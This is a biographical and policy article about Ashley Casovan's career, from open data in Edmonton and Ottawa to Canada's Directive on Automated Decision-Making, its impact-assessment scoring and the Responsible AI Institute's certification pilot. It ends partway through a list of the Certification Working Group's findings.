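# Ashley Casovan: from Canadian government digital policy to AI governance

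## From open data in Edmonton to AI policy in Ottawa

Ashley Casovan is a Canadian specialist in technology policy. Since October 2023 she has been managing director of the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and digital governance. She still held the post on 2 December 2026, when she published a column titled *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. She studied political science and economics, and came to AI through open data, data that a government publishes for anyone to use. Since then she has worked on Canada's rules for automated government decisions, the certification of AI systems, and the training of people who govern AI inside organisations.

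Her main posts, some with approximate dates, are these:

- 2008: community organiser in New Hampshire for the Democratic campaign behind Barack Obama
- From about 2010: City of Edmonton, open data and open government, ending as adviser to the chief information officer
- By 2016: Government of Canada, lead of the Open Government Portal
- 2017 or 2018 to August 2019: Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, director of data architecture and innovation, or "data and digital"
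- August 2019 to 2023: executive director of AI Global, an Austin nonprofit that later became the Responsible AI Institute
- October 2023 to the present: managing director of the IAPP AI Governance Center

AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation or state decides how to build, buy and use AI. Much of it is administrative work. In a November 2026 opinion piece, *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan asks that every use of AI have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. An agency that wants software to sort benefit claims, for instance, would have to say who is responsible for it, what could go wrong for claimants, and which tests supported its approval.

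In Canada's federal government, many rules of this sort come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. Other departments run their own programmes and systems, but they must follow the Secretariat's management rules, including those on data and technology. Casovan worked in the Secretariat's Chief Information Officer Branch, where her job was to write strategy and policy for departments to follow.

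### Political organising

Casovan gave her fullest account of how she got there in The 311 Podcast's *Governing A.I. with Ashley Casovan*, an interview with Paul Bellows for a series on digital public services. The recording is undated, but she speaks as a serving federal director, so it predates her departure in August 2019.

She earned her BA at the University of Alberta in 2007. She told Bellows that, like most political science students she knew, she wanted to save the world, until Ian Urquhart's course on Alberta politics turned her attention to problems closer to home. When the IAPP hired her, she told the organization that Albertans can be wary of government intervention, and that growing up among them left her wanting to make government more transparent and restore confidence in how it uses data.

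After university, Casovan did community organising and worked on political campaigns, including Obama's in 2008. The Obama campaign based its decisions on evidence more than she had seen in provincial or municipal politics in Alberta. She says that as a "lowly political organizer" she could tell this was different but did not understand what was going on. She gives no details, but a campaign with good voter records can, for example, choose which doors to knock on instead of guessing.

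In a later account, the University of Alberta's *Five Things I Learned About Making Artificial Intelligence Safe*, from 2024 or after, Casovan recalls learning in New Hampshire that without the right policies, data could also infringe on people's privacy or lead them to wrong decisions. The lesson may have become clearer in hindsight, since she had by then spent years writing such policies. She claims less on the podcast, where she says that once she had a government job, she kept asking where the data was and why she could not get it.

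### Edmonton's catalogue and dashboard

Open data has practical uses as well as democratic ones. The City of Edmonton describes it as a way for anyone to see the data behind City decisions or build an app from it. In an early example, Edmonton's transit agency released its timetables in 2009 in a format that software could read. Within two years, this had led to Google Maps support, iPhone apps and a service that texted riders the next departures.

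The City opened a general catalogue on 13 January 2010 with 12 datasets. They included the locations of parks and historical buildings and a list of planned road closures, according to *Open Data comes to Edmonton* (Male, 2010). Mack Male is a local blogger who built applications on the City's data and became one of its more persistent critics. Chris Moore, then the City's chief information officer, told Jedras, in *How Edmonton embraces open data*, that the first catalogue ran on a free Microsoft platform with one and a half staff. A better catalogue replaced it in July 2011.

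Casovan told Bellows that she "built the open data portal there". In *Edmonton's New Open Data Catalogue!* (2011), the City of Edmonton thanked several information technology and communications employees without naming them. She was probably one of a handful of people who worked on it. In the City's *Inside the Open City Workshop*, a colleague who had worked on the catalogue mentions travelling with "fellow blogger Ashley" to CityCamp, a Chicago meeting on technology in local government, in January 2010. The post gives no surname, but the date is consistent with her later conference biographies, which describe her as active in open data from 2010.

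Her name does appear in connection with one release. Some time after June 2011, Edmonton published five datasets on its city council, covering meetings, agenda items, motions, attendance and votes. In *City Council data now available in Edmonton's open data catalogue*, Male thanked Moore, Casovan and their team, along with the city clerk's office. The public could already read this information in the minutes, but a program cannot easily count votes in prose, so the City put it into tables. Male found so many records missing that he held off on statistical analysis.

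Casovan developed the Citizen Dashboard, according to *Ashley Casovan* (2016), a speaker biography from the International Open Data Conference. The dashboard put such data to a different use by publishing each service's actual result beside the City's target and marking the pair red, yellow or green. A City official told GovLoop, for *Looking Inside the Maple Leaf*, that it began with six measures and grew because residents asked for more. The first measures covered transport, including potholes filled and buses on time, according to ICMA's *Edmonton's Citizen Dashboard*. The dashboard also showed missed targets. At the time of the GovLoop interview, the fire service was missing its goal of getting a full team to the scene within eight minutes.

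Fewer people used the tool than its makers might have hoped. *citizen dashboard* reports Male's February 2016 survey of the 31 candidates for a council seat. Most of those who commented on the tool liked it, but one, a City employee, had not known it existed. Only 14 candidates replied, so the results are at best an indication.

### The federal portal, and some uncertain dates

Casovan moved from Edmonton to the federal government to work on open.canada.ca, the Open Government Portal. Ottawa had opened its first open data site, data.gc.ca, in 2011, while she was still in Edmonton. Male counted 261,077 datasets on it at the launch. All but 781 of them were geographic files, many of them useless without mapping software. Statistics Canada listed a single government-wide portal among the federal open data commitments for 2014 to 2016, and the government relaunched the portal in November 2014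 (Price, 2014, *Canadian Government Relaunches Open Government Portal*).

By 2016 she was the portal's lead, responsible for getting departments and agencies across the government to publish what they held. *Open.Canada.ca* (2018), a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presentation on the portal, cites low public trust as a reason for open government, reporting that 46% of Canadians trusted government institutions.

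How long she spent in each government is less clear. BetaKit's *Director of data and digital for the Government of Canada leaves*, a news item on her 2019 departure, gives more than six years in federal service and more than five in Edmonton. Roth (2019), in *Ashley Casovan named executive director of Austin-based AI Global*, gives over seven years and five. Either pair adds up to more than eleven years before August 2019, which would put her start before the autumn of 2008, when she was organising in New Hampshire. She may have had an earlier job at the City, or someone may have rounded the figures up. The dashboard's launch date offers a partial check. Male (2014) puts it in 2012, and the City of Edmonton's *Open Data Strategy* puts it in 2013. If she stayed until the launch, she reached Ottawa in 2012 or 2013, and if she started in Edmonton in 2010, she spent closer to three years there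 than five.

Sources also differ on her last federal title. FWD50 (2017), an Ottawa conference on digital government, introduced her as the newly appointed director of data architecture and innovation. Roth used nearly the same title when reporting her departure two years later. BetaKit's report of the departure called her "director of data and digital", the title she also used when introducing herself to Bellows. The two titles probably refer to the same job, since the duties match closely.

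### One portfolio in three parts

That job had three parts. The first was enterprise data, meaning how departments collect, use, store and move their data, and how systems fit together across the whole government. It included the Secretariat's work on Canada's Data Strategy Roadmap, which Roth credits her with leading. The second was AI strategy and policy, and the third was open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change.

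The combination puzzled her when she took the job, but she came to think that the parts had to be developed together because each depended on the others. A department needs organised records to build a dependable AI system, and outsiders need to see the system's code to check how it works. She told Bellows that she brought in open source to make the government's use of AI transparent and accountable.

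The Government of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper* shows the open-source work most clearly. Another conference biography, FWD50's *Ashley Casovan*, lists "Leading Open First initiative" among her projects. The whitepaper names no author, so how much of it she wrote is unknown. It covers open standards (published formats that let different systems exchange data), the use of open-source software, and the release of the government's own software as open source. It does not cover open data because other teams handled it.

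The whitepaper's case for openness is largely commercial. A department that buys closed software in a proprietary format depends on one supplier for every repair and extension, and pays for each licence. With open code and open formats, it can change suppliers, and other departments can reuse what it has already paid for. The whitepaper acknowledges that openness was spreading more slowly in Ottawa than in the United States, Britain or France, and attributes this to poor understanding of the benefits and a risk-averse culture in technology and procurement.

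### Policy before release

Casovan went from publishing data to writing rules because she wanted more open data. A government can release a dataset only if somebody knows that it exists, knows where it is, and is able to release it. At the portal, she found that the government often lacked the policies and governance to meet those conditions. "It's really boring to talk about policies," she conceded, but she was tired of asking why and moved to the enterprise architecture team to work on the cause. She later applied the same reasoning to AI almost unchanged.

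Edmonton's experience partly supports her view. Moore relied on a "coalition of the willing", the departments that were happy to publish. By June 2014 the catalogue held 437 datasets, with two or three added each week, but the City had approved only 8 of the 35 requests that residents had publicly submitted, and some had waited nearly three years without a reply. Male blamed the lack of an open data charter or a council motion, without which the City's departments had little reason to cooperate. He also blamed a shortage of staff, which a policy does not fix. The City then consulted 826 citizens on an Open City Policy, and its later Open Data Strategy reported 1,300 datasets. The policy may have contributed to this growth, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of money or time.

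The same history is also a reason not to read her argument too strictly. Edmonton began with a dozen datasets and hardly any staff, and developers still made useful things from what it published. Moore advised other cities to jump in and start small. That works while a few willing departments supply the data, but less well for a portal that must draw on every department of a national government, which was the problem Casovan faced.

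### From data to AI

She told Bellows that AI was "the exact same sort of problem". She defined it broadly, to include data analytics and predictive modelling, some of which governments had used for twenty or thirty years. Her federal examples were mostly of this older kind, such as detectors that warn of train derailments and maps that predict floods. All of them depend on data, so poor records will make the service inaccurate, and carelessly collected ones may bias the results or breach someone's privacy. Anyone who wanted to build a model on a dataset responsibly therefore had to ask the same questions she had asked about releasing one. She also concluded that government should extend the controls it already had for other technology rather than treat AI as wholly new.

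Even so, she said she felt "super fraudulent" at the start and thought she should not be the director of anything to do with AI. On her first day she had to sit on a panel about AI, and she told her team she shouldn't. But the moderator, Canada's chief statistician Anil Arora, asked about data and how it related to AI, and she could answer those questions.

Even later, Casovan did not call herself an AI expert. She said her knowledge of data had let her play an influential part because the problems were similar, and she gave much of the credit to luck and her colleagues. Michael Karlin, the only member of the AI team when she took it over, came from policy and ethics, and Noël Corriveau was a lawyer. Together they had much of the expertise needed to write rules for government, work that did not require designing algorithms.

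The likeness between data and AI has a limit, which Casovan came to later in the interview. Someone who publishes a dataset leaves other people to decide what to do with it, but someone who automates a decision has to settle beforehand how to weigh one person's rights against the needs of a community. She said that people make such judgements all the time without spelling them out, and that writing the criteria down for a machine would be "so, so difficult".

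## Canada's rules for automated government decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department that wants to automate a decision to assess how much the decision could affect people. The result determines which safeguards the department needs. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the Directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Directive applies to federal departments, not companies or provinces.

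### Drafting in the open

Karlin began the work before Casovan arrived. Casovan told The 311 Podcast that he "really kick started identifying the issues" and drafted a white paper on responsible AI in government. The paper led the team to focus on automated decisions, because that was how departments were thinking about and using AI at the time. Corriveau, on assignment from the Department of Justice, worked on the legal issues. Casovan also credited the chief information officer, Alex Benay, and the president of the Treasury Board, whose support let the team fill a gap in policy rather than just point it out.

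The team put its drafts in Google Docs so that companies, academics, civil society groups and other governments could take part. Casovan admitted that this broke existing government rules. She thought it was worthwhile because nobody was an expert on AI, so officials had little reason to write the policy alone. The Secretariat's launch announcement called the process "unprecedented in government for its degree of collaboration and openness" but did not mention that it had broken rules.

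The hardest part was the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels. In a 2018 workshop paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau called scoring "our greatest challenge". The team had developed two scoring systems and thought neither was optimal. He asked researchers at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to suggest better questions and scoring methods, and to test the questionnaire on real cases to see whether the levels made sense.

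Corriveau wanted an electronic survey instead of the usual text-heavy assessment, so that outsiders could compare results across departments. He also had public opinion in mind, citing a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who could get government support such as employment insurance. An early version of the survey, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions, and the current one has 106.

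Sources give different dates for when the Directive took effect. The official text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), gives 1 April 2019, with compliance required by 1 April 2020. A summary titled *Canada Treasury Board’s Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives 26 November 2018, more than three months before the launch; that date may come from a draft. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 1 April 2020, which was the compliance deadline.

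### Which systems it covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from June 2025, sets five conditions. The Directive applies only if a system meets all of them:

- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments.
- The department built or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified an older system since then.
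- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production, so that its results affect real clients. A pilot counts if it contributes to real decisions.

The condition about judgement is broad. The Directive covers tools that screen résumés, and tools that summarise an applicant's file for an officer even if the officer makes the final decision. It applies regardless of the technology, so a set of hand-written rules can count as much as a neural network. But it doesn't cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation clearly sets that age limit, since applying the limit requires no judgement.

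The rules also don't cover much of the government's AI. Casovan's examples of federal AI, such as derailment detectors and flood maps, would not normally be covered, because they aren't used to make decisions about particular clients. Some large institutions are exempt too. The best known is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and is exempt under its own statute. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not.

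### What happens before launch

A project team must consult the department's lawyers at the concept stage, before it builds or buys anything. At the start of the design phase, it completes the AIA for the first time so that it knows which duties to plan for. It must then test the data and model for unintended bias, check that the data is accurate and current, assess security risks, and decide how to monitor results. Clients must have a way to challenge a decision.

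Shortly before launch, the team completes the AIA again to check that the answers describe the system it built. The department publishes this final version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the site that Casovan once led. After launch, the department must keep monitoring the system, publish information on how well it works, and update the assessment on a schedule or when the system changes.

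Casovan told members of Parliament, in testimony republished by openparliament.ca, that most departments buy AI systems instead of developing their own. A department that buys proprietary software must make sure the government keeps the right to test it, and to let outside reviewers test it, for an audit, investigation or court case.

### How the scoring works

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage that risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, divides the risk questions into six areas. The last column below shows invented scores for an imaginary system that sorts applications for a disability benefit.

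| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The total is the raw impact score. Data carries slightly more points than impact, which fits Casovan's view that many problems with AI begin with data.

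The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department can take 15% off its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level. A score of up to 25% puts a system at Level I, which means it should have little or no effect on people. Level II (moderate) goes up to 50%, Level III (high) goes up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

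The imaginary benefit system scores 90 points out of 169, or 53%. Suppose the department earns 61 of the 77 mitigation points. That is 79%, just short of the 80% threshold, so the system stays at Level III. With one more point, the department would pass the threshold and could deduct 13.5 points from the score. The score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the system would drop to Level II.

That single point matters because a human must make the final decision at Level III, while the system may decide alone at Level II. However, the deduction can never lower a system by more than one level. A system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85%, well inside Level IV.

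Casovan described the mitigation questions as "kind of like bonus points". She stressed that the AIA measures only the degree of impact. She said that whether a system is good and whether the government should use it were questions for people "way above my pay grade".

The Secretariat instructs teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which seems to work against the purpose of the exercise. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it can make a system look safer when the team knows less about it. Completing the AIA a second time should catch some of these gaps.

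### How duties grow with the level

Some duties, such as legal consultation and testing for bias, apply at every level. Others increase with the level, as shown in the table, which is based on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as amended in April 2023.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of how the system works | Same as Level III |
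| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

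The reviewers can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or contractors. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

At Level I, the department can publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common results. At higher levels, when it refuses a client a benefit or service, it must explain that decision to the client, including the system's role, the data and criteria used, and the main factors that led to the result.

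In December 2023, members of Parliament asked Casovan why the assessment was important. She said the team had wanted to protect people without more oversight than necessary (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*). A permit system that makes small, reversible decisions shouldn't need the same scrutiny as a system that decides who may enter the country.

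### Was it the world's first?

When the IAPP hired Casovan in 2023, it wrote that she had led the development of "the world's first AI policy". Sébastien Lemire, a member of Parliament, repeated the claim in similar words at the December hearing. At the same hearing, Casovan described her work more modestly as "leading the first version of the directive" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023).

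Taken literally, the IAPP's claim is wrong. Canada already had a $125 million national AI strategy, which Corriveau mentioned in his 2018 paper. The idea of an impact assessment did not start with the Canadian government either. When Bellows asked whether Canada was first, Casovan limited her answer to the federal level and said New York City had done a similar version. She added that academics had been calling for such a tool and that European privacy law already required comparable assessments.

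Casovan did claim that Canada was the first country to turn the concept into something its government used. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly her own account. It is fair to say she "led" the work if that means leading the team that finished the Directive, but Karlin had started the project, and Casovan readily said that it was "not just me".

### Two rounds of changes

The Secretariat originally planned to review the Directive every six months but later changed this to every two years, perhaps because six months left little time to learn from one version before starting on the next.

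The third review led to a new text in April 2023, which the chief information officer announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. New systems had until October 2023 to comply. Existing ones had until April 2024 to meet the requirements on explanations, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how a system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. The early version of the Directive dealt with services to people outside government, but the current guide also includes federal employees and job applicants.

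In late 2024 the Secretariat consulted on proposals from its fourth review. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed that departments:

- test systems for accuracy and possible infringements of human rights, as well as for bias
- record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use them to correct problems
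- make it quick and easy for clients to challenge a decision
- send the Secretariat a summary, before launch, of how the system meets the Directive

The draft also removed the requirement to release government-owned source code. This would have been a step back from the openness Casovan had argued for, although departments would still have had to consider open-source software.

The revised Directive followed in June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. The revised Directive seems to include at least some of the proposals. For example, the Secretariat now tells departments to approve their assessments as well as update them, and its instructions refer to a second reporting requirement that the 2023 text lacked.

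### Evidence on compliance

Departments were slow to publish assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an undated article from the Directive's early days, cites a Globe and Mail report that only the Treasury Board itself had published one. The Board replied that publication was up to each institution and that more would follow. The compliance deadline may not have passed by then, so this is weak evidence that departments were breaking the rules.

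The Canadian government had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. Nearly half came from the immigration department. The assessments on the Open Government Portal include one on tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications and another on a hiring pilot at the Treasury Board Secretariat. One added later covers facial recognition in the passport programme.

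In November 2025, the government released the federal AI Register, a public list in which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 institutions. That total isn't directly comparable with the figure of 22, because the Register includes systems still in development and many that play no part in administrative decisions, and 86% of its entries are for internal use. Neither figure shows how many systems required an assessment, which one would need to know to calculate a compliance rate.

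Das and colleagues also found that the Register contains little about the training and discretion of the people who operate the systems, or about how they handle uncertain results. They warn that it could offer "visibility without contestability". A citizen might learn that a system exists without learning enough to challenge what it did. Their study did not cover the AIAs, which contain more about risks and safeguards, but it is still a reason not to treat publication as proof of accountability.

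### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious weakness is that departments assess their own systems. A team that wants to launch a system also answers the questions that determine how much scrutiny it gets. According to Research Money, a commentator named McKelvey has made the related criticisms that a questionnaire may be a limited way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation.

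The Secretariat oversees compliance, can ask for documents to support a team's answers, and requires outside review from Level II upward. These checks help less when a team wrongly scores a system at Level I, because nobody outside the department has to review it before launch.

The quality of the answers also depends on who gives them. IT departments handled many of the early assessments. Deshaies, an official who works on the AIA, said in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that technical staff may be ill-equipped to judge legal questions or effects on human rights. Officials reported better results when lawyers and subject specialists took part, and the Secretariat now recommends mixed teams.

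Other critics worry about what happens after a system launches. Seval and Canaan argue in *Addressing gender bias in AI* that a static assessment cannot fully protect people against gender bias. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and stronger human oversight of advanced systems. The group also wants mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compares its proposed safeguards to those in aviation and nuclear power.

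The Directive already requires monitoring and regular updates, so the word "static" is a little unfair, although departments choose how often to update. A benefits office would struggle to meet aviation standards for every tool it uses. The proposal to record complaints and overrides was a more modest response to the same problem.

The Directive does not apply to national security systems, under the Treasury Board's broader policy on digital services. These may include some of the systems with the most serious consequences for individuals. The Secretariat says that its approach is evolving and that departments should follow every requirement they can without harming national security. It says they can sometimes publish an AIA, because the form avoids sensitive information. This is only advice, and outsiders have little means of checking whether a department has followed it.

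### Generative AI and the missing standards

In the IAPP's 2023 profile, Casovan said the Directive was still sound and could be useful to other countries. But her team had written it before ChatGPT was released, and she thought generative AI caused different harms that needed different safeguards.

The later guidance supports both parts of her view. Because the Directive applies to decisions rather than to a particular technology, it covers a generative tool that summarises a client's file for an officer, but not the same tool when an employee uses it to brainstorm or draft a document, even though the result could contain errors or expose private information. Departments must manage those risks under other rules, such as privacy and security rules.

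Casovan also told the parliamentary committee that, from the start, departments trying to comply with the Directive had wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but "unfortunately, that wasn't developed". A department might know, for instance, that it had to test a system for bias but have no agreed way to tell whether the system had passed.

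## AI Global, the Responsible AI Institute and the certification of AI systems

In certification, an independent body checks whether a product, an organisation or a person meets set requirements and states the result. This can provide the kind of pass mark that Canadian departments lacked. From August 2019 to October 2023, Casovan tried to build such a test for AI systems at AI Global, the Austin nonprofit that became the Responsible AI Institute.

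### A nonprofit funded by its members

The University of Texas, the insurer USAA and the software company CognitiveScale founded the Institute in 2017, according to AI Global's announcement of her appointment (2019). Its later press releases give the year as 2016.

Casovan inherited three projects. The Responsible AI Portal collected standards, policies, datasets and software. The Designer was an online assessment that helped teams anticipate problems such as bias or weak security. The Check was a certification mark to help consumers recognise trustworthy AI services. Much of her work was to turn the idea of this mark into requirements that an auditor could apply.

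Companies funded the Institute. In spring 2023, it had 18 corporate members, five full-time staff and no grants or government funding, its partnerships director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, told Cybersecurity Law Report. Members also contributed expertise, which the five staff needed to write requirements for both banks and hospitals. But the arrangement made the Institute dependent on companies that might later want its approval.

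Casovan argued for certification in late 2020, when the Institute announced a partnership with the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. She said that high-level, non-binding principles were "simply not enough given the scope, scale, and complexity of these tools". A lender can endorse fairness, for example, without comparing its software's rejection rates for men and women.

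The partners allowed 12 to 18 months to define requirements, have an accreditation body validate the programme, design a framework for independent auditors and then try it on real systems. AI Global launched a beta version, probably in 2021, and renamed itself the Responsible AI Institute at the same time. American Express, the health insurer Anthem, Deloitte and EY were among those that helped to design and pilot it, according to the Institute's *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding*. In June 2022 the Institute still described the programme as under development. It later named Seth Dobrin, formerly IBM's global chief AI officer, as president to work with Casovan and speed up adoption.

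### Who checks the certifier?

A certificate is worth little if anyone can issue one. The Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes a chain of organisations that is supposed to prevent this:

- A standards body publishes a standard, a document of agreed requirements.
- A scheme owner draws on standards and other sources to write a scheme, the detailed requirements for a particular kind of product or organisation, and keeps it up to date.
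- A certifying body carries out the conformity assessment, the examination that establishes whether the requirements are met, and decides whether to certify.
- An accreditor confirms that the certifying body is competent.

For example, a bank that wants a certificate for its lending software might hire an accounting firm to examine the software against the Institute's scheme. The Standards Council, Canada's accreditor, will already have examined the accounting firm and does not need to examine the software.

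The Institute chose to certify single AI systems rather than whole organisations, partly because others were already writing standards for organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies, roles and risk controls, so a company could meet it and still run a badly designed system. Lefaivre Škopac compared the Institute's approach to that of the Green Building Council, which rates particular buildings and not the companies that own them.

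### How the scheme worked

The Institute assessed each use of AI separately because the risks differ. Its first three certifications covered lending, skin disease detection and automated employment decisions. For each use, staff worked with outside experts to list possible harms, and adjusted the questions, weights and required evidence. In lending, for example, they found that an opaque system could make it harder for customers to spot errors in their eligibility or price.

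Each version had 89 to 100 questions, grouped into six dimensions. The table gives examples of what assessors looked for, based on the Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program* (2022). The scores are invented and are for an imaginary lending system.

| Dimension | What assessors looked for | Invented score |
|---|---|---:|
| System operations | Suitable model, good data, human involvement | 85% |
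| Explainability and interpretability | Notice to the people affected, reasons, a way to challenge results | 70% |
| Accountability | Clear oversight, documented design choices | 90% |
| Consumer protection | Privacy, possible harms, steps to reduce them | 75% |
| Bias and fairness | Bias testing, staff training, relevant research | 45% |
| Robustness | Accuracy tests, checks for changing data, contingency plans | 85% |

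Under the 2022 rules, a system needed at least half the available points in every dimension, so high scores in some dimensions could not make up for a failing score in another. If a system met this minimum, its total score determined its level: certified from 50%, silver from 60%, gold from 70% and platinum from 80%. With equal weights, the imaginary system averages 75%, enough for gold, but it fails because it scored 45% for bias and fairness.

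Assessors generally gave an answer 0 points ("needs improvement"), 1 ("satisfactory"), 3 ("good") or 5 ("excellent"). If every question counts equally, a system rated satisfactory throughout earns only 20% and fails, so the scoring is stricter than the labels suggest. To reach 50% without any excellent answers, a system must be rated good on at least three quarters of the questions and satisfactory on the rest.

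Under the scheme, a company could assess itself, which Lefaivre Škopac thought best suited to low-risk systems. It could also ask the Institute or a partner for an outside review with recommendations, or seek the formal mark, which only an accredited certifying body was supposed to award. By spring 2023 the Institute had run dozens of assessments as workshops, some included in membership packages. Lefaivre Škopac said the workshops helped technical, legal and marketing staff who rarely spoke to one another agree on what responsible AI required.

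Most of the evidence consisted of a company's answers and documents. These can show whether a team tested for bias and what it did with the results, but they are less direct than having an outsider test the system.

### The Canadian pilot

In mid-2022 the Responsible AI Institute and the Standards Council announced a pilot. Casovan said in the Institute's announcement that the pilot would give organisations "clear guidance" on responsible AI practices. The company under assessment was ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution with nearly 800,000 clients.

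The plan seems to have changed. In spring 2023, Cybersecurity Law Report described EY using the Institute's scheme to assess ATB's automated lending. The final account describes two separate assessments, neither of which concerned lending. EY examined how ATB managed AI across the organisation, and the Institute examined a single recommender system.

To assess ATB, EY turned the requirements in a draft of the then-unpublished ISO/IEC 42001 into specific controls and documents, and compared these with ATB's existing practices. ATB also completed Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment before and after the exercise, so that the Council could see whether working towards the standard changed the result.

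ATB's mitigation score rose, and the company made the impact assessment a required practice. The Council called this a "potential link" between certification and better risk management. That caution is justified because the pilot involved one company and no comparison group. ATB was also answering the same questionnaire for a second time, after EY had helped it find gaps. The Council acknowledged that a certifier would normally only assess a client, not help it comply. The Council's published report does not give the scores.

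The hardest task for both EY and ATB was checking that their list of ATB's AI was complete. Models can be used in departments that no one thinks of as technical, or be built into a supplier's product or ordinary business software. EY also found that people disagreed about what words such as "organization" and "bias" meant in the draft. Canada reported this to the international committee, but too late to change the standard.

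The Institute assessed ATB's "Next Best Conversation" system, which suggests topics for ATB staff to discuss with customers. The Institute first adapted its scheme to this use. ATB then answered the questions and supplied documents, and the Institute's staff reviewed and scored them. Fairly AI, a company that sells AI compliance software, helped test controls that needed more technical expertise.

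The Institute removed or changed about 5 of its roughly 100 questions as a result. Some requirements did not apply to a recommender, and the Institute adjusted the required scores because it considered the system low-risk. The Institute's announcement, *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*, reports that the system received a provisional certification but gives no score or level.

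### How independent was the result?

ATB was a member that helped fund the Institute, and it had built its responsible AI practice with the Institute's support. The Institute then assessed ATB without a formal auditor, using a scheme the Institute had written. Under the process the Institute had announced in 2022, an accredited third party was to perform the audit.

In the pilot's defence, its purpose was to test the scheme, and a cooperative company that already had good records was a sensible place to start. The Institute was not allowed to coach ATB or Fairly AI during the assessment. The certification was only provisional, and the Standards Council openly reported the missing auditor and recommended using trained assessors next time. Companies also routinely pay the bodies that certify them, which is one reason for having accreditors.

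These replies defend running the pilot more persuasively than they defend the certificate. The pilot showed that a real company could answer the questions and that most of them made sense, but not that an assessor with no ties to ATB would have reached the same verdict. A better test would have been for two outside firms to score the system separately and compare their results. The small number of changed questions is also hard to interpret, because a low-risk recommender may not have tested the parts of the scheme that matter most in lending or medicine.

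EY had a weaker connection to the Institute. Cathy Cobey, one of EY's two main contributors to the pilot, had joined the Institute's advisory board around the time of the renaming. This connection matters less because EY was applying the international standard, not judging the Institute's scheme.

Casovan left as executive director in October 2023 and joined the governing board. Var Shankar, the Institute's head of policy and delivery, succeeded her. The Council published its findings after she left, but the Council's report names her among the people who played a "critical role".

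### What the Certification Working Group wanted from governments

The 2020 partnership also produced a Certification Working Group, chaired by Craig Shank, a former head of standards at Microsoft. The group spent about two years interviewing AI developers, auditors and academics. Its report, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), lists Casovan as a contributor.

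The group argued for certification using the example of how people trust restaurants. Few diners inspect the kitchen, but they know that the staff have had food safety training. The group also argued that laws cannot cover every detail of a fast-changing technology, and that legality alone doesn't earn trust, as payday lenders and robocallers show. Independent checks can fill some of the gap between what the law requires and what customers need to know.

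The group thought that much of the necessary machinery already existed, including experienced certifiers of complex computer systems. But it found three main gaps:

- **Weak demand.** Certifiers must train staff and develop tests before they can sell anything. Few will do so until buyers show that they want certificates.
- **Unready standards.** The planned management standard would not certify particular systems, which some laws might require. Existing methods also struggled with AI that changes after release, gives probabilistic answers or contains a supplier's opaque model.
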